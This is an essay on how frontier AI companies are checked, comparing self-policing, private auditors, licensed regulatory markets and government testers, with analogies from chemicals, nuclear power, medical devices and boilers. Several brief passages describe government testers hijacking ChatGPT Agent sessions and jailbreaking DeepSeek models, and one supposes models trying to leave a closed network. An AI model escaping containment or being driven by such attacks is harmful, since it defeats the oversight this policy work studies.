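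Anthropic openly changed one of its promises in February 2026. Since 2023, its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had committed it to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 removed that commitment for situations in which Anthropic has no significant lead over its competitors. In its place, Anthropic offered public roadmaps for safety and regular risk reports.

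Anthropic argued that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It also found that tests often couldn't clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that no company could build the strongest safeguards without help from governments and the rest of the industry. These reasons are serious, but they applied at least partly in 2023 too. Sofi (2026) argues in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that voluntary arrangements like this won't survive competitive pressure without outside oversight, and that the companies have more or less admitted this in their own policies.

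Investors still bought Anthropic's shares when it went public nine months after the change, so any damage to its reputation was manageable. An audit costs much less than a pause, so companies will probably keep the promise to hire an auditor. They will come under pressure when an auditor finds a problem that would take months to fix.

### Two industries that policed themselves

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt from 1989. In the programme's first decade, outsiders didn't verify that members followed the codes, and the association expelled no company for ignoring them.

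Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000). US plants have to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, so King and Lenox could compare members' releases with those of other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, adjusting for how toxic each chemical was. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. Pollution fell across the industry, but after the programme began it fell more slowly at members than at non-members.

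King and Lenox think some companies joined for the reputation and then did little because nobody would catch them. The study doesn't prove that membership made companies worse, since members differed from non-members in ways the data may not capture.

Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran, however, estimated in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident at members' plants by about 70 percent, although in a companion paper they too found that members did worse on pollution. One plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If the same holds for AI, companies will take voluntary controls against theft of their model weights more seriously than controls that stop a model from breaking into other people's systems.

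US nuclear power companies built a stricter system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other operators, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the heads of all the member companies, so a chief executive whose plant does badly has to face peers who know about it. The industry's own insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

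Joseph Rees describes how this worked in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could shut down the whole industry. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. The drop can't all be attributed to INPO, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules over the same period.

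The NRC also gave INPO much of its power. INPO spent years warning Philadelphia Electric about poor management at its Peach Bottom plant, but the company took the warnings seriously only after the NRC closed the plant in March 1987. The NRC had learned that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter about Philadelphia Electric's leadership, and within months the company's president and chairman had both left.

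Inspection is the clearest difference between the two programmes. INPO sent experts to inspect the plants, while Responsible Care at first relied on members to assess themselves. Operators who ignored INPO also risked higher insurance premiums, the contempt of people they met every year, and closure by the NRC. US nuclear operators at the time mostly sold power in separate territories, so they could show each other their mistakes without losing customers.

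The accord resembles INPO in calling for outside inspection, but its consequences are closer to those of Responsible Care. The six companies have some reason to fear each other's accidents, since a disaster at one could bring strict laws for all, but they also compete for customers and staff. A chief executive at the accord's regular meetings would therefore be much less willing than a nuclear operator to tell the others about a failed control. No US agency can currently shut down a frontier AI company's training the way the NRC can shut down a nuclear plant.

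### Why a voluntary promise may still be worth having

The best argument for the accord is speed. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that mature standards for AI risk could easily take decades, and that rather than wait, companies should publish rough commitments early, find out what goes wrong and revise them. He compares this to releasing a basic version of a product and improving it. On this view, critics should worry less about gaps in the first version than about whether companies keep revising it and resolve the questions they left open.

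Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, and his wife is its president, so he has an interest in the approach. The risk is that a company can weaken a promise whenever keeping it becomes burdensome, and Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge was a revision too. Early commitments would be more credible if companies had to publish each change and their reasons for it, as SB 53 requires for safety frameworks.

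Companies can act quickly on promises that suit them. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* notes that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched a joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, five days after the first White House commitments in July 2023. If the six companies hire competent auditors on time, those auditors will also have a year's practice before the Illinois audits begin.

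A public promise also gives outsiders something to judge a company by. Before the accord, a company without an outside auditor could say it had never agreed to have one. The Cato Institute adds that audit records could help courts tell recklessness from an honest mistake after an accident. The records can help only if they survive and the court can see them.

Finally, legislators can turn a promise into law. Safety frameworks began as voluntary policies in 2023, became a common commitment at Seoul in 2024, and are now compulsory for large developers in California. The companies had already written frameworks by the time California acted, so they couldn't easily claim that the task was impossible. The National Law Review suggests that Congress could do the same with the accord by setting minimum standards for auditors' independence, their methods and how defects are fixed, while leaving technical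 details to companies and auditors. Such a law might stay useful longer than one that prescribed particular safeguards.

AI Central warns that if Congress copies the accord, six large companies will have written a law that they already satisfy but that smaller rivals must pay to comply with. That is a fair objection to copying the text unchanged, but legislators can set stricter terms and exempt smaller companies, as Illinois did.

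## Should private audits replace government inspection or support it?

Private audits can support government inspection but can't replace it, because no private auditor can force a company to open its files or halt a training run. Government testers in the United States and Britain currently can't either. The debate is therefore about who should check the companies in the future and which powers only the government should have.

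### Four positions

The Trump administration wants companies to police themselves. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," the White House wrote in June 2026, adding that such overreach would chill free speech and innovation. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) also reports that Trump cancelled an earlier signing because he feared losing the American lead over China. Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal. The best argument for self-policing is that a company's engineers watch a training run as it happens and can stop it within minutes, while an outsider first has to learn how the system works.

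Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to work under an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could revoke their accreditation. The government would have final approval over the nonprofit's standards. They reject self-policing as companies "grading their own homework", but they also don't want to depend "entirely on governments to have the technical expertise, capacity, and agility" that the work requires. They argue that publishing more information isn't enough, since many safety details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. An auditor can read the secret material and publish a conclusion.

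Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give private organisations a larger role. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023) they propose that governments "require the targets of regulation to purchase regulatory services from a private regulator". It would work roughly like this:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate at which models may break into outside systems.
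2. Private organisations apply for a licence by showing that their rules and tests achieve that outcome.
3. Every AI company must hire a licensed regulator and obey it, but can choose which one.
4. The government measures the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients miss the target.

An auditor checks a company against existing criteria, but these regulators would also write the detailed rules. Competition among them should reward whoever finds a cheaper or quicker way to reach the government's target. Fathom, a nonprofit that backed California's SB 813, promotes a similar scheme of "independent verification organizations". SB 813 lets the state approve such organisations but doesn't guarantee them any customers.

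Other advocates want the government to do the inspecting. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which the Department of Energy would test the most advanced models. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Congress has not passed the bill. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that with only about five frontier companies to examine, "a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent" than a private industry that would first have to be built.

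### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" on 9 September 2026. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, added that industry standards should complement mandatory federal safeguards and not replace them. The details are in OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint from June:

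- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models before release.
- Private assessors certified by CAISI would regularly examine security, internal monitoring and models that a company uses only internally.
- An independent auditor would check each large developer's compliance every year.
- Federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

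OpenAI's plan is therefore close to that of Brundage and colleagues, but adds a government tester. That tester, CAISI, could only recommend changes, and a company could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. In September Lehane went a little further, writing that governments should set shared safety thresholds for when development should slow or stop. He did not say who could order a company to stop, and the accord OpenAI signed twenty days later gives nobody outside the company that power.

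The Institute for Security and Technology objects that Congress could override state laws on the day it passed the federal act, while the test methods and certified assessors would take years to develop. In the meantime, companies might face no working rules at either the state or federal level.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to stop a release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it describes its proposal as running from transparency and independent evaluation to "government authority to block or deter dangerous deployments". According to Quartz (2026), the evaluations would be mandatory for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Institute for Security and Technology compares the plan to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft, because the government could also reverse a deployment that failed. The plan combines independent evaluators with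 the power that supporters of direct inspection want. In the proposal, Anthropic (2026) says it is more confident about some parts than others.

Anthropic and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in the rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. In August OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, and Fortune (2026) reported an expert's doubts that safety was its only motive. The suspicion is reasonable, but Lehane wants the federal rules to cover only a few well-resourced laboratories and to exempt startups, so OpenAI would bear costs that its smaller competitors avoid.

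### What government testers can do today

| Tester | What it may see | Can it block a release? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | Whatever a company agrees to show, sometimes including unreleased models without safeguards | No |
| CAISI | Unreleased models under voluntary agreements, and any model whose weights are public | No |
| US agencies under the order of 2 June 2026 | Models with advanced hacking skills, for up to 30 days before selected partners get them, if the developer agrees | No |

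In November 2023, Britain set up its institute and the United States announced the body that became CAISI. CAISI's agreements with developers focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

Voluntary testing has found defects. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had discovered two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. Combined with another attack, the flaws let an intruder take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. For this work, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes, model versions without safeguards, and its safety monitor's chain of thought. These results come from OpenAI's own account, and OpenAI decided what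 the testers could see.

Both bodies mainly test models and their safeguards. They would probably not learn that a network filter was off in three of forty internal tests, because that requires the company's logs. An auditor under the accord might find this out, but would know much less than they do about subjects such as nerve agents. Private audits and government tests therefore mostly check different things at present.

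The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of classified tests of hacking ability. Developers can then choose to give the government access. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

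A clause near the end of that part of the order says that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. A company can therefore withhold a model from the NSA, or release it even after a bad result. The scheme covers only hacking ability, so a model wouldn't qualify just because it might help someone make a biological weapon.

Outsiders know little about how the scheme works. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had finished the testing framework by early August but not released it. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even say who took part, though Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has asked the White House to publish the framework. Some secrecy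 makes sense, because a published list of hacking tests would help developers train for them and attackers learn from them. But that doesn't justify withholding the names of the participating companies or the rules for choosing a model.

### How the positions compare

| | Self-policing | Private auditors under a public overseer | Regulatory market | Direct government inspection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
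| Technical skill | Highest | High but scarce | Depends on who applies for a licence | High in classified fields, otherwise hard to hire |
| Speed | Minutes to days | Weeks to months | Quick once it exists, but slow to build | Depends on staff and budget |
| Access to secrets | Complete | By contract, unless a law requires more | A condition of doing business | By law, once a legislature grants it |
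| Resistance to capture by industry | None | Depends on the overseer | Weak if companies can shop for leniency | No fees from the company, but other pressures |
| Power to stop a dangerous activity | Only if the company wants to | None | Some, if the government enforces its decisions | Yes, once a legislature grants it |

Governments have some resources that private auditors can't easily match. OpenAI lists classified intelligence, secure computing, and expertise in biological, chemical and nuclear defence. For example, an official with a security clearance can compare a model's answer about a pathogen with classified intelligence on what attackers still lack.

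Governments find it hard to hire AI specialists. The US Tech Force, launched in December 2025 to recruit technical staff, had hired only 10 people by late May 2026, according to Defense One. But the UK institute's reports to OpenAI suggest that a government can assemble a capable team.

The speed of government testing depends on politics as well as staff. A federal shutdown in autumn 2025 lasted 43 days. Under OpenAI's deadline rule, a long shutdown could let a company release a frontier model that CAISI had not finished testing. Congress could avoid this by pausing the deadline during a shutdown or by funding the testers through fees on developers.

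The regulatory market has particular difficulty with catastrophes because the government is supposed to judge each private regulator by its clients' results, and disasters are rare. Suppose a lenient regulator lets the yearly chance of a disaster rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The chance of no disaster in five years is still 0.99^5, or about 95 percent. The lenient regulator would most likely have the same clean record as a strict one, and might have attracted more clients. The government could measure something more frequent, such as how often models try to leave a closed network, but it would then need good data from inside the companies.

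Europe's system for regulating medical devices is fairly close to a regulatory market. Governments approve private certifiers, and each manufacturer picks one and pays it. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland audited the quality system of the French company PIP for more than a decade. For much of that time, PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the evidence. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, and their agency took the implants off the market.

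TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too and that its task did not include testing the implants. The government inspectors weren't quick, since surgeons had already been reporting ruptures, but they didn't depend on PIP for their income and could act on what they found. The European Union has since required certifiers to make unannounced visits.

Regulators who do their own inspections can also come under an industry's influence. The FAA has long let Boeing employees do part of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. In a 2016 Boeing survey cited in a House committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX crashes, 39 percent of the responding employees with this role said they perceived undue pressure. An AI regulator short of engineers could likewise end up delegating its tests to the companies it regulates. The Institute for Security and Technology already sees a risk in OpenAI's blueprint,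 because CAISI would develop some of its measurements with the companies it measures.

A government may also abuse its power. O'Brien quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, who fears that officials could "weaponize" the NSA's discretion against companies they are clashing with, like Anthropic. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had moved in March to remove Anthropic from military work, while the NSA continued to work with it. A government with the power to block releases would need to publish its criteria and allow a quick appeal to a court, or a company might lose a product launch over an unrelated dispute.

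Studies of government inspection in other fields give mixed results. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had picked at random for safety inspections with 409 similar ones that it hadn't (*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, 2012). Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 percent relative to the others. In Gujarat, the researchers who had reformed the private pollution audits also tested more frequent visits by the regulator's staff. According to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the extra visits more than doubled the number of inspections but did not significantly reduce average pollution. The regulator was already using its judgement to find the worst plants, and the extra random visits rarely found new ones.

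The Gujarat results suggest a division of labour for AI. Auditors could check logs and approvals at every company and send their full reports to a small government team. The team could then focus on the worst findings, repeat some of the tests and order a halt if necessary. For this to work, the government needs legal rights to see the reports and to stop training runs as well as releases. A power limited to public releases would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in.

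### Companies that signed nothing

Self-policing under the accord covers six companies. Microsoft, Amazon and foreign developers did not sign it, and the June order doesn't require them to do anything. Private audits also cover only companies that volunteer, unless an audit is a condition of something a company wants. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies refuse to use frontier systems that have not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. Brundage and colleagues would put audit requirements into government purchasing. Both ideas would reach companies that did not sign the accord, but only those that want to sell to the government.

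A licensing or inspection law could cover every company that offers a frontier model in the country, but it would be hard to apply to a foreign company that publishes its weights for anyone to download. A government can still test those models without needing the company's agreement, as CAISI did in its evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published in September 2025. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the test.

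CAISI's parent department promotes American AI, so DeepSeek might call the tester biased, though other researchers can download the weights and check the results. The evaluation covers only the finished model, so it can't show how DeepSeek guards its training runs. No government can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied. Lehane concludes that the United States will eventually need compatible standards abroad. Neither American auditors nor American inspectors could enforce those standards in another country.

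### Do weak audits delay stronger rules?

Critics worry that voluntary audits provide false comfort. A legislator who hears that independent auditors already check AI companies may see less need for a law, even if the audits are superficial.

Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz found experimental support for this concern in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019). They told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes, then asked what regulation participants wanted. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. The experiments measured opinions in a survey, so they don't show that voluntary programmes have stopped laws from passing. But the effect on officials is relevant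 because they help write the rules.

The accord might have a weaker effect, because not every developer joined and the public knows about the break-ins. So far it hasn't visibly slowed legislation. In the two months after the signing, Representative Trahan's proposals for a federal law became stricter on state pre-emption. California also added its two laws on AI auditors in the autumn. Two months is a short time, though, and legislators might have done more without the accord.

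Defenders of early audits reply that good rules need skilled inspectors and standards that have been tested in practice. The history of steam boilers supports their argument. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began inspecting and insuring American boilers in 1866, long before most states regulated them. Its engineers developed construction standards that many manufacturers followed. After a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905, the state passed a boiler safety law. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code in 1915, and states gradually wrote it into law. Insurers' inspectors still carry out many of the inspections those laws require.

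The example also shows the danger of delay, since people kept dying in boiler explosions during the four decades between the first private inspections and the Massachusetts law. Hartford had a better incentive to be strict than most AI auditors have, because it had to pay when a boiler it insured blew up. A lenient inspection could cost it far more than losing a client would.

Hartford also published lists of boiler explosions in its magazine, so engineers and legislators could study failures at many factories. Under the accord, legislators have no right to see what auditors find. Auditors may still get better at their work, but the people who write the first federal standard will learn little from the audits unless companies release the findings or a law requires them to.
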